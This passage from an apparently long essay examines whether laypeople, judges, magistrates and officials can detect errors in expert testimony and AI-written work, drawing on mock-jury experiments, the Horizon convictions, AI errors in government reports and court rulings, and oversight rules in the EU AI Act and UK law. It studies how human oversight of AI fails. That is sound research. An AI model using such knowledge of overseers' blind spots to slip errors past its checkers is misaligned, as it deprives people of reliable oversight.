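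Jurors seem to respond most to an explanation that satisfies them. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three experiments with 1,853 mock jurors, who considered testimony from an expert on touch DNA, which people leave on things they handle. They varied the expert's gender, whether the expert had a doctorate or a bachelor's degree, and whether the expert had personally processed the evidence. None of these consistently affected verdicts. Only jurors' satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted how expert they thought the witness was, which in turn predicted their verdicts. Some of the influence may run the other way, since people who already believe a witness probably find the explanation more satisfying.

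Goldman would be glad that a doctorate alone did not win the case. But a satisfying explanation is a poor substitute for a sound one, because under the researchers' definition, people can be satisfied with an explanation that specialists would reject.

### Opposing experts

The obvious remedy is to have another expert point out the flaw. Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, gave mock jurors a written trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no opposing testimony, some read standard testimony from a prosecution expert, and some read testimony from a prosecution expert who addressed the defence expert's methods.

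Jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of all the expert testimony. If the remedy had worked, the criticism would have damaged the flawed research more than the sound research. They convicted more often whenever an opposing expert appeared, whether or not that expert discussed the methods and whether or not the original research was sound. The general doubt hurt the defendant because jurors discounted the defence's expert.

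Suppose jurors reject 30% of flawed studies and 30% of sound ones, and an opposing expert raises both figures to 50%. The jurors now reject more of the flawed studies, but they are still no better than chance at telling flawed studies from sound ones.

Kovera attributes the scepticism to two rules of thumb, that experts say what they are paid to say and that a field has no consensus if its experts disagree. Both are reasonable for someone who can't follow the argument, and they resemble Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests and whether they agree. But each side in a trial looks for an expert who will support it, so disagreement between two experts is weak evidence that their whole field is divided.

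When Kovera's team asked experts to testify against flawed research, the experts identified the flaws, so the problem was not with them. This weakens the hope that an error is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, because a juror can hear a correct objection and still be unable to tell it from the objections any hired expert would make.

How the expert presents the objection may matter. In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the research and explain why they undermined the conclusion. Jurors who saw it did become more sensitive to the quality of the research. This is a single experiment, but a council could easily try the idea by asking a critic to show the duplicated rows in a staff count instead of calling the count unreliable.

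### Cross-examination and deliberation

In cross-examination, the expert has to answer questions about the flaw in person. In Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), this did not help mock jurors recognise poor construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. Cross-examination did help mock jurors recognise a missing control group in Austin and Kovera (2015).

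In a later experiment by Chorn and Kovera (2019), an expert had given a child an intelligence test. In one version, the expert bluntly conceded under questioning that the result might be invalid because of experimenter bias, since the expert had tested only children who school officials thought might need remedial classes. The 192 mock jurors were no better at judging the test's quality after hearing such questions. Chorn and Kovera allow that a different cross-examination might have worked, but they could not think of anything else to include. Questioning seems to help jurors mainly with flaws they already partly understand.

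These results all concern individual judgments, but real jurors talk to each other before deciding. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, put 192 students into 32 juries of six. The juries heard a case about a worker who blamed colon cancer on chemicals called PCBs. One expert described a good study of PCBs in rats, and the other described one that had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. Salerno and colleagues varied which side had the good study, so that sympathy for the worker alone would not produce the right answer.

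Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts' credentials, fees and history of testifying. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from one to six, before and after deliberating:

| | Better expert, before | Better expert, after | Weaker expert, before | Weaker expert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heard about the flaws** | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |
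| **Heard only the personal attacks** | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally before deliberating. Afterward, they rated them about 1.5 points apart, compared with 0.4 points among the other jurors. Deliberation apparently helped people use the objection, which may be why experiments on individuals so often find that cross-examination fails. Unlike Levett and Kovera's jurors, these jurors came to trust the better expert more.

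The evidence on verdicts is less clear. Verdict scores, which combined each juror's choice with their confidence, rose by about 1.2 points out of 22 in both groups. Hearing about the flaws showed a benefit only after the analysis accounted for how much each juror enjoys thinking. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. The other 19 agreed on the wrong verdict or could not agree within half an hour.

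Some of what persuaded jurors had nothing to do with the science. About 80% of their comments on the experts concerned the substance, and 14% concerned things like credentials and pay, which the researchers had made similar for both experts. Juries that spent more of their discussion on these irrelevant matters were somewhat more likely to reach the right verdict. Salerno and colleagues think jurors who had understood the science used such remarks to win over those who hadn't. The result comes from 32 juries and is only just statistically significant, so I would not base training for councillors on it.

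### Judges and lawyers

Under *Daubert*, judges are supposed to stop bad science before jurors hear it. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges the harassment case, with the psychologist's study either sound or flawed. The judges were equally willing to admit both versions, and very rarely mentioned the flaw when explaining their decisions. Chorn and Kovera got the same result in a study of 111 judges that used an unreliable intelligence test and a possibly biased tester. In a national survey that Palo Alto University describes, 91% of state judges thought screening expert evidence was a proper job for them, but only 52% felt their education had prepared them for it.

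When Kovera's team showed lawyers the harassment study, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude it, whatever its quality. They also questioned the sound study's design as often as the flawed ones. A judge who relied on lawyers to point out flawed studies would therefore learn almost nothing from their objections. The same would be true of someone relying on an AI critic that finds fault with every report.

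So jurors may trust evidence because a judge let it in, while the judge lets in flawed and sound evidence alike.

### When groups help

The classic argument for letting a group decide is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. It assumes that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, that each is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and its accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows.

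With 11 jurors, a correct majority needs at least six right votes. The probability of exactly k right votes is C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k jurors are right. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives the third row of the table:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
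|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | 40% |
| **3** | 65% | 35% |
| **11** | 75% | 25% |
| **101** | 98% | 2% |

Voting therefore makes a group more accurate than its members on questions most of them get right, and less accurate on questions most of them get wrong. Panel members who usually spot a missing control group would spot it more reliably by voting, but if they usually overlook a confound, the panel would overlook it almost every time. Consistent with this, pooling the votes of Carro's judges before a debate, when most of them were wrong, did not help.

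Jurors' errors aren't independent, because they hear the same witnesses and a charming expert may mislead all of them at once. Suppose each of 11 jurors is right 60% of the time. If they always judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they instead all follow a shared impression in half of all cases, and that impression is also right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time overall.

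Voting also makes poor use of what only one person has noticed. Suppose each member of an 11-person committee independently has a 10% chance of spotting that a report counts some staff twice. The chance that a majority will spot it is about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one member will is 69%. If that person speaks up and can show the others the duplicate entries, the committee will catch most such errors.

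Committees also raise mistaken objections. If each member has a 5% chance of raising an unfounded objection to a sound report, there is a 43% chance that at least one will. Discussion helps only if the committee can tell good objections from bad ones, and the experiments with opposing experts suggest that its ability to do so depends heavily on the kind of error. It makes sense for a council to collect everyone's objections in writing before anyone speaks, then discuss them, and vote last.

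### AI evidence and proposed Rule 707

Researchers have begun to include AI in simulated trials. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, participants read about a psychopathic defendant and judged the expert witness. Their confidence in the expert fell when they learned that the expert had used AI. This looks like the general scepticism Levett and Kovera found, because participants couldn't tell from the use of AI alone whether the analysis was right. To test whether jurors can detect AI errors, researchers would have to give some participants AI work with a planted error and others sound work.

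Some practitioners worry about the opposite reaction. Runyon (2025), in *AI evidence in jury trials*, quotes Jawwaad Johnson of the National Center for State Courts, who says that people often treat what AI tells them as factual. Both reactions could occur, because people may trust an AI's answer when they read it themselves but think less of a paid expert who relied on one. In the same article, the lawyer and researcher Maura Grossman warns that too much caution about faked evidence could make jurors cynical about genuine evidence too.

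Jurors may also have to decide who is at fault when AI does harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the blame for two such incidents, and a third of them gave some to the AI system. When they learned that the system could not legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim or the system's user. This gives some experimental support to Elish's worry that people will absorb the blame for a machine.

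Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert who relies on an AI tool must show that the method is reliable. The rule does not clearly apply when a witness with no expertise just reports what the AI produced. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a summary in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

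A proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by holding such output to the standard for expert testimony. The judiciary published a draft for public comment in August 2025. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed the comments, which were mixed, and decided not to send the rule forward. It revised the text instead. Under the revised version, whoever offers the AI evidence would have to:

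1. show that it will help the judge or jury and rests on sufficient facts or data;
2. show that it comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case;
3. ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it;
4. give the other side reasonable notice.

In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests, in place of the expert.

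Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to consult technology specialists in the autumn, and the revised text would need a new round of public comment. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October 2026 symposium was to consider whether the rule is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

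The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them, and Bellin would rather extend it to cover what an AI told them. The committee doubts that the existing rule fits, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Jury research gives reasons to doubt that Rule 707 would work as intended. The rule depends on judges to recognise unreliable methods, which the judges in Kovera's experiments mostly failed to do. The committee's draft note does suggest concrete questions, such as whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. A judge can check for a validation study more easily than spot a confound, but judging the study's quality still requires recognising unreliable methods. The note also suggests telling jurors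 that machines make mistakes, but such a general warning could lower their trust in good evidence as well as bad.

### How far the comparison goes

Jurors, like non-specialists overseeing AI, must judge whether an objection to technical work is sound. The Wellington double count resembles a missing control group, because most people can see why it matters once somebody points it out. The objection to comparing councils by staff per thousand households is more like a confound, because a listener has to understand why the difference between the councils could explain the result. Jurors have been bad at this even with an expert's help.

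However, most overseers of AI lack a juror's protections. In a trial, the opposing lawyer is paid to attack the evidence. Nobody has that job when a chief executive sends an AI-written plan to a council, so the experiments on cross-examination and opposing experts may overstate how much help councillors would get.

In other ways the overseer is better off than a juror. A councillor can look up a citation in two minutes, which a juror can't do. Mock jurors are at a further disadvantage, since Salerno's sessions took about two hours in total and the participants were students earning course credit. A paid rater who checks hundreds of outputs can also learn from feedback if the employer mixes in some known errors, while a juror decides one case and may never find out whether the verdict was right.

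The committee's point about cross-examination applies differently to AI systems. An AI system can't be embarrassed under questioning, but an overseer with access to it can test it on cases with known answers, or change one input and see whether the conclusion changes. The overseer can repeat such tests a thousand times, which no human expert would tolerate. For a system that does the same narrow task repeatedly, this could expose more errors than a lawyer's questions would, though it would help less with checking a single report on one city's schools.

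Criminal juries also have a rule that they should acquit if they remain unsure, because the prosecution has to prove its case. A council with doubts about an AI-written report often has no such rule, and with a budget deadline approaching it may adopt the recommendation because no other is ready. It could decide beforehand which claims the report's authors must prove, and what happens to the schools if they can't.

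## Magistrates and elected officials

Magistrates' courts, which sit without a jury, decide most criminal cases in England and Wales. In *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, a speech at a Microsoft event in February 2026, the justice secretary, David Lammy, promised to keep more cases in those courts and to increase the number of magistrates to 21,000 by 2029. He also wanted more AI in the courts, which Coast FM's *Magistrates and judges to use more AI, says Lammy* (2026) reported as a call for "more AI-assisted magistrates".

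The pilot that Lammy described is narrower than that. It gives legal advisers and district judges, who are professional judges in the magistrates' courts, AI tools for transcribing material and summarising judgments. But in April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) announced that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was available on the devices of judicial office holders, who include lay magistrates. Magistrates will also receive AI-written material from police, lawyers and defendants, whether or not they use AI themselves.

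The government's main reason for using AI is to save time. Lammy said that an AI tool in the probation service had transcribed over 150,000 meetings and saved more than 25,000 hours, which is about ten minutes a meeting. That leaves little time for checking, since replaying half an hour of recording to test a transcript takes three times as long as the transcript saved.

### What the judiciary asks of a magistrate

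The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers all judicial office holders under the Lady Chief Justice, and their legal advisers, but doesn't mention magistrates by name. According to the guidance, AI can help judges find material they "would recognise as correct" but is a poor way to find information they can't verify. This is good advice for a judge who knows the law, but a lay magistrate would recognise far less of the law and so could safely ask AI much less under the same rule.

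The list of signs that a document may be AI-written has a similar problem. It includes unfamiliar case names and arguments that don't fit the judge's "general understanding of the law in the area", but most case names are unfamiliar to a lay magistrate. Other signs, such as American spelling or a leftover chatbot refusal, are visible to anyone but are also the easiest for a careful user to remove.

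In October 2026 the judiciary published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI will support judicial decisions, not replace them. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's assessment of the evidence. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled, and a steering group will examine new uses before they begin. The central requirement, quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), is that the responsible office holder must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work.

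Anyone with enough time can review and approve an output, but verifying it also requires something to compare it with. The judiciary's pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Magistrates would need those results for their own kind of work to know whether a quick read is enough.

### What a legal adviser can catch

Lay magistrates have a specialist to help them. *The Criminal Procedure Rules* (2025) require a legal adviser to give them any legal advice they need, whether or not they ask for it, including the relevant law, binding decisions of higher courts, the range of sentences and the steps for reaching a decision. The parties can comment on the advice if they are present. If a defendant's chatbot has invented a precedent or quoted the wrong maximum sentence, there is a good chance the adviser will notice or look it up.

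The adviser has much less power over the facts. *Practice Direction (Justices: Clerk to Court)* (2000) barred advisers from taking any part in finding facts, although they could use notes of the hearing to remind magistrates of the evidence. The current rules allow an adviser to question a witness to clarify the evidence, but no court officer may decide a contested question of guilt.

Suppose the prosecution in an assault case relies on an AI summary of 4,000 phone messages, and the summary leaves out the one message in which the other person threatened the defendant. The adviser can explain what counts as self-defence, but somebody has to read the messages to find the omission. The judiciary's guidance requires judges to read the underlying documents, and a defence lawyer would have a strong reason to search them, but many defendants in magistrates' courts don't have a lawyer.

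AI transcription could also weaken the adviser's check. Notes a person took during the hearing are an independent record, so they can expose a mistake in an AI summary. If the notes and the summary both come from the same AI transcript, they will agree even when both are wrong.

Advisers are also under pressure. New Law Journal's *'Vote of confidence' in magistrates welcomed* (2026) quotes the chair of the Magistrates' Association warning that good advisers were leaving for better-paid jobs. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* reports a backlog of 379,400 cases in the magistrates' courts at the end of 2025. Spending ten minutes checking an AI summary in each of those cases would take advisers about 63,000 hours.

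No published experiment appears to measure how well lay magistrates, or lay judges in other countries, find errors in AI output. The closest evidence comes from professional judges who used a much simpler tool.

### Judges with risk scores

American courts have used algorithms for years to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, combines nine facts about a defendant into a score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these tools, most of which are older statistical formulas rather than modern AI.

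The tools are only moderately accurate. A common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to one who didn't. Guessing would give 50%. In one review of six tools used before trial, the results ranged from 64% to 73%.

The best evidence on how judges use these scores is a field trial of 1,891 cases, in which researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the score. Judges who saw it followed the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change their rates of wrongly harsh or wrongly lenient decisions. A related analysis found that always following the tool would have been less accurate than the judges' unaided decisions, and that the tool recommended cash bail too often.

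A better algorithm might reverse that result. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. These estimates depend on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

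Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's risk score and found that a group of them did better than its recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address was a poor guide to misconduct. Both groups had information beyond the score, but only the better judges used it well. Similarly, a magistrate who has watched a witness give evidence has information the AI lacks, but a nervous manner may be weak evidence that the witness is lying.

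Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these studies show no sign of over-reliance. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the algorithm's influence declined over time. But the judges were experienced, had their own view of the case, and received a number or a short recommendation. A lay magistrate reading a fluent summary has less experience to check it against.

In an early experiment, laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial tool, but the researchers told them after each case whether they had been right. People in later experiments who didn't get this feedback did considerably worse. In another experiment, seeing an algorithm's advice made people more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than the algorithm itself, as were many of the participants using chatbots.

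### Officials who already have a view

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use predictions in public decisions. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

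The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again whether the prediction came from an algorithm made no significant difference. This selective adherence is especially worrying in an overseer, because a checker who shares a system's bias will tend to agree with it.

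However, the third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to such bias. If they are right, awareness can reduce the bias, though it may fade as people forget the scandal. The experiments therefore don't establish that public officials generally follow advice selectively.

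*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related result from Dutch police officers who used a mock crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference. Such officers will reject an absurd recommendation but may accept a wrong one that fits their intuition.

Elected politicians have prior views too, and many were elected because of them. A Danish team led by Martin Baekgaard asked 954 politicians to interpret information about public services, and they were more likely to misread it when it conflicted with their political attitudes. The researchers expected more evidence to overcome this, but politicians who received more evidence relied on their attitudes even more. A councillor who has long wanted to close small schools may therefore be a poor judge of a report that recommends it, and adding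 citations to the report may not help.

Training may help more. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) surveyed 3,521 local politicians and offered a random group a course on using evidence. The course improved their statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, though political pressures still affected how they used it. Another experiment, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases*, recruited 232 mayors, councillors and other local officials in the United States. Neither study tested AI output, but both show that researchers can recruit politicians for experiments like these. Researchers could give some politicians a sound AI-written report and others the same report with a planted error.

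Lack of time is another obstacle. Nick Clark of the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, describes part-time councillors who face piles of technical papers alongside other jobs and family commitments. He proposes giving councillors AI tools to analyse what staff send them, and includes an AI analysis of a Wellington transport paper as an example. Such tools could provide the criticism of staff papers that councils usually lack, though councillors would still have to judge the objections.

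### The Horizon convictions

The Horizon convictions in British courts show what can happen when nobody can test a computer's output. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 in branches run by subpostmasters. Most were self-employed shopkeepers, and they were liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

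Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a machine worked unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters could seldom produce such evidence because Fujitsu, which had built Horizon, held the records of its faults. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her computing expert could suggest ways Horizon might have failed but could not show that it had failed in her branch, and the jury convicted her.

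Magistrates' courts did no better, and in December 2020 a Crown Court judge overturned six of their Horizon convictions. Many defendants had pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, so no court ever examined the figures in their cases.

It might seem reasonable to trust a system that works properly almost everywhere. But prosecutors only looked at branches with shortfalls. Suppose that in 10,000 branches, 40 subpostmasters steal money in a given year and Horizon invents a shortfall in another 40. The software is right about 99.6% of branches, yet half of the people it incriminates are innocent. (The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any system that flags a small number of suspects.)

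Each court also saw only one case, in which an unexplained shortfall looked like theft. Hundreds of such shortfalls among people with no criminal record suggested a fault. Subpostmasters discovered this pattern when they found each other, and 555 of them sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on the costs of bringing the case. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of the remaining convictions.

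Better-educated magistrates or jurors probably wouldn't have prevented this. They needed the fault records and the other cases, and the organisations that had them were defending the software.

### Who found the errors

Recent AI failures in government have mostly been much easier to expose, yet the people responsible for checking still missed them.

West Midlands Police should have checked its report on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans before sending it to Birmingham's safety advisory group, and the group could have asked for the source of the report's claim about a match against West Ham. Looking up that match would have taken a minute. When members of Parliament later questioned the force, its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that it didn't use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, having learned that the source was Copilot, and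 he retired soon afterwards. It took a parliamentary inquiry and an inspection to find out how the West Ham match got into the report, and the home secretary received the inspectors' findings two months after the match the report was written for. In February, Coast FM reported a Sky News finding that at least 21 police forces were still using Copilot.

In Australia, the employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, published in July 2025, contained errors that Deloitte's own reviewers and then the department should have caught. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found them after publication. One clue was a book he had never heard of, attributed to a law professor whose work he knew, on a subject outside her field. The report also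 contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed, much as PwC later said about Tromsø.

Anyone in the department could have looked up that book in two minutes. Rudge's advantage was knowing which of the many references to doubt. A minister without that knowledge would have to look up all of them.

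Two American cases show that judges' expertise doesn't prevent errors in AI-assisted rulings if they don't use it to check the drafts. In the summer of 2025, the federal judges Julien Neals, in New Jersey, and Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Neals's ruling misquoted earlier cases and misreported how some of them had ended. Wingate's named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the state law at issue. Both judges later explained, in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, that junior staff had used AI and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity.

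Wingate responded by requiring a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The copies work as certificates because a reader can compare each quotation with its source without searching for it. A council could ask anyone who sends it a report to attach copies of its sources, and a magistrate could ask an unrepresented defendant for the page of the judgment that an argument depends on.

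The lawyers who spotted these mistakes were paid to read the rulings closely, and their clients stood to lose from them. Magistrates usually explain their decisions briefly and aloud. An AI error that influenced such a decision could easily leave nothing for a lawyer to check later.

The dispute over Wellington's staffing ran through 2026 and was harder to settle. Deloitte and the council's managers were best placed to check the figure of 330 surplus staff. Union officials objected almost at once, but the council paper that exposed the double counting came nine months after the report. Councillors who wanted to act on the report in its first month would have had good reasons to doubt the figure but no way to correct it.

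### Errors that nobody reports

Like the published lists of fake citations, these cases over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Suppose government reports contain 50 invented sources and 50 faulty methods, and outsiders find 20 of the invented sources but only one of the faulty methods. A minister reading about these in the news would conclude that AI mostly makes up references, although the two problems were equally common.

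The cases also leave out successful checks. When a councillor asks about an odd figure and staff quietly correct it, no journalist writes a story. Every case above is a scandal that would not have happened if the responsible checker had succeeded. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often such checks fail, or to conclude that outsiders are generally better at checking than officials.

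The cases do show that a report can have several formal layers of review without anyone looking up a reference. Among those who eventually did, Rudge knew the field, the American lawyers had clients to protect, and the Wellington union had jobs to defend. An official who signs off a report often has neither the knowledge nor a strong reason to look for errors.

An institution would have to examine work that nobody has complained about to find unreported errors. A council could pick 30 of its AI-assisted reports at random and pay specialists to redo the analysis. If they found no serious errors, the council could be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of its AI-assisted reports contained any. That would be expensive, and it wouldn't rule out an error rate of 5%.

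## What laws and training methods assume about the checker

Few institutions pay anyone to redo a random sample of their work, so few know how many errors their checkers miss. Yet some laws require a person to oversee certain AI systems, and a common training method rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. Both depend on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

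Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The design must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

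Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. Wrong advice still misled the students in Skitka's study and the doctors in the Pakistani trial after they had been taught about the machines' errors.

Competence is a higher bar, but the two articles don't define it or set a hit rate that an overseer must reach. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also says that Article 14 doesn't specify well how much overseers have to understand. An overseer who is competent when appointed could also slowly lose that competence. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned a new programming library. Using AI left the developers worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average saved them little time.

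The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet, because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

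The rules would probably not have helped in a case like Tromsø either. The educational uses on the high-risk list concern admitting, assessing and monitoring students, and a chatbot that helps write a school closure plan does none of these.

### Does a second checker help?

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

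How much the second person adds depends on whether the two people miss the same errors. Suppose each of them catches 30% of wrong identifications. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so together they catch 51%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still catch only 30%.

Two people who work separately may still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that 25 of 100 wrong identifications are easy to spot and 75 are hard, and that each person catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each person catches 30 of the 100. Together they catch about 25 of the easy errors and 14 of the hard ones, for a total of 39, compared with 51 if their misses were independent.

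The second person also raises the number of false alarms. If each independently rejects 10% of correct identifications, 19% will be rejected by at least one of them. Giving the two people different evidence would help more. One could compare the faces while the other finds out whether the suspect was in the city that day.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, covers decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly significant effects. It treats such a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These safeguards don't apply if the human involvement is meaningful.

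This gives organisations a reason to describe their human checks as meaningful. It could also leave a job applicant worse off with a conscientious reviewer who is bad at spotting errors than with no reviewer, because an applicant with no reviewer at least has a right to contest the result.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this test to recruitment. Most of the employers it studied thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making decisions alone. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but only glances at the red candidates before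 rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. It considers a recruiter meaningfully involved when they weigh every candidate's score and answers and can also consult the candidates' CVs.

The test is a good way to catch rubber-stamping, but its examples cover what the manager looked at, not whether the manager could recognise a wrong score. Recchia's freelancers did careful research rather than rubber-stamping, yet on average they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The judiciary's rule on verifying AI outputs also doesn't address whether the person checking can recognise an error.

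The details may change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance from March, and *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in November. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Parliament set a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The rules on automated decisions don't apply to their decisions if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody takes that opportunity.

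### Does required oversight legitimise bad systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people seem unable to do the overseeing that the policies require. As a result, governments that assume the oversight works feel safe adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and the agencies and vendors responsible can avoid blame when people are harmed. The blame can fall instead on the human overseer, who becomes what Elish calls a crumple zone.

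Suppose a city refuses to buy a fraud detection system because 10% of its accusations are false. The vendor then offers to have an official review every accusation, and the city agrees. If the official catches 30% of the false accusations, the other 70% still go ahead, and none of them would have happened if the city had kept refusing.

Green's second problem is harder to establish than the first, because it depends on what governments would have done without the promise of oversight. If the city would have bought the system anyway, the official prevents three false accusations in ten. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may sometimes be unable to provide oversight, but they see it as one layer of a wider system for managing risk. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The official passes that test if few of the rejected accusations are true.

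A person in charge can also help, even if they catch few mistakes on their own, by confirming mistakes that others point out. Someone who is falsely accused knows their own case and has a strong reason to find the mistake. An official who would never have noticed it may be able to confirm it once the accused points it out. This is a reason to give people the right to be heard by somebody who can change the decision.

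Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process and could refuse to approve it. Laux demands a similar justification.

The weakness of this plan is that the public reviewers would be laypeople too. Their question would be easier, though, because they wouldn't need to understand the algorithm to see how many errors the overseers caught in tests. Judging whether the tests were fair is harder, and mock jurors were poor at spotting flaws other than a missing control group.

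### When approval is the goal

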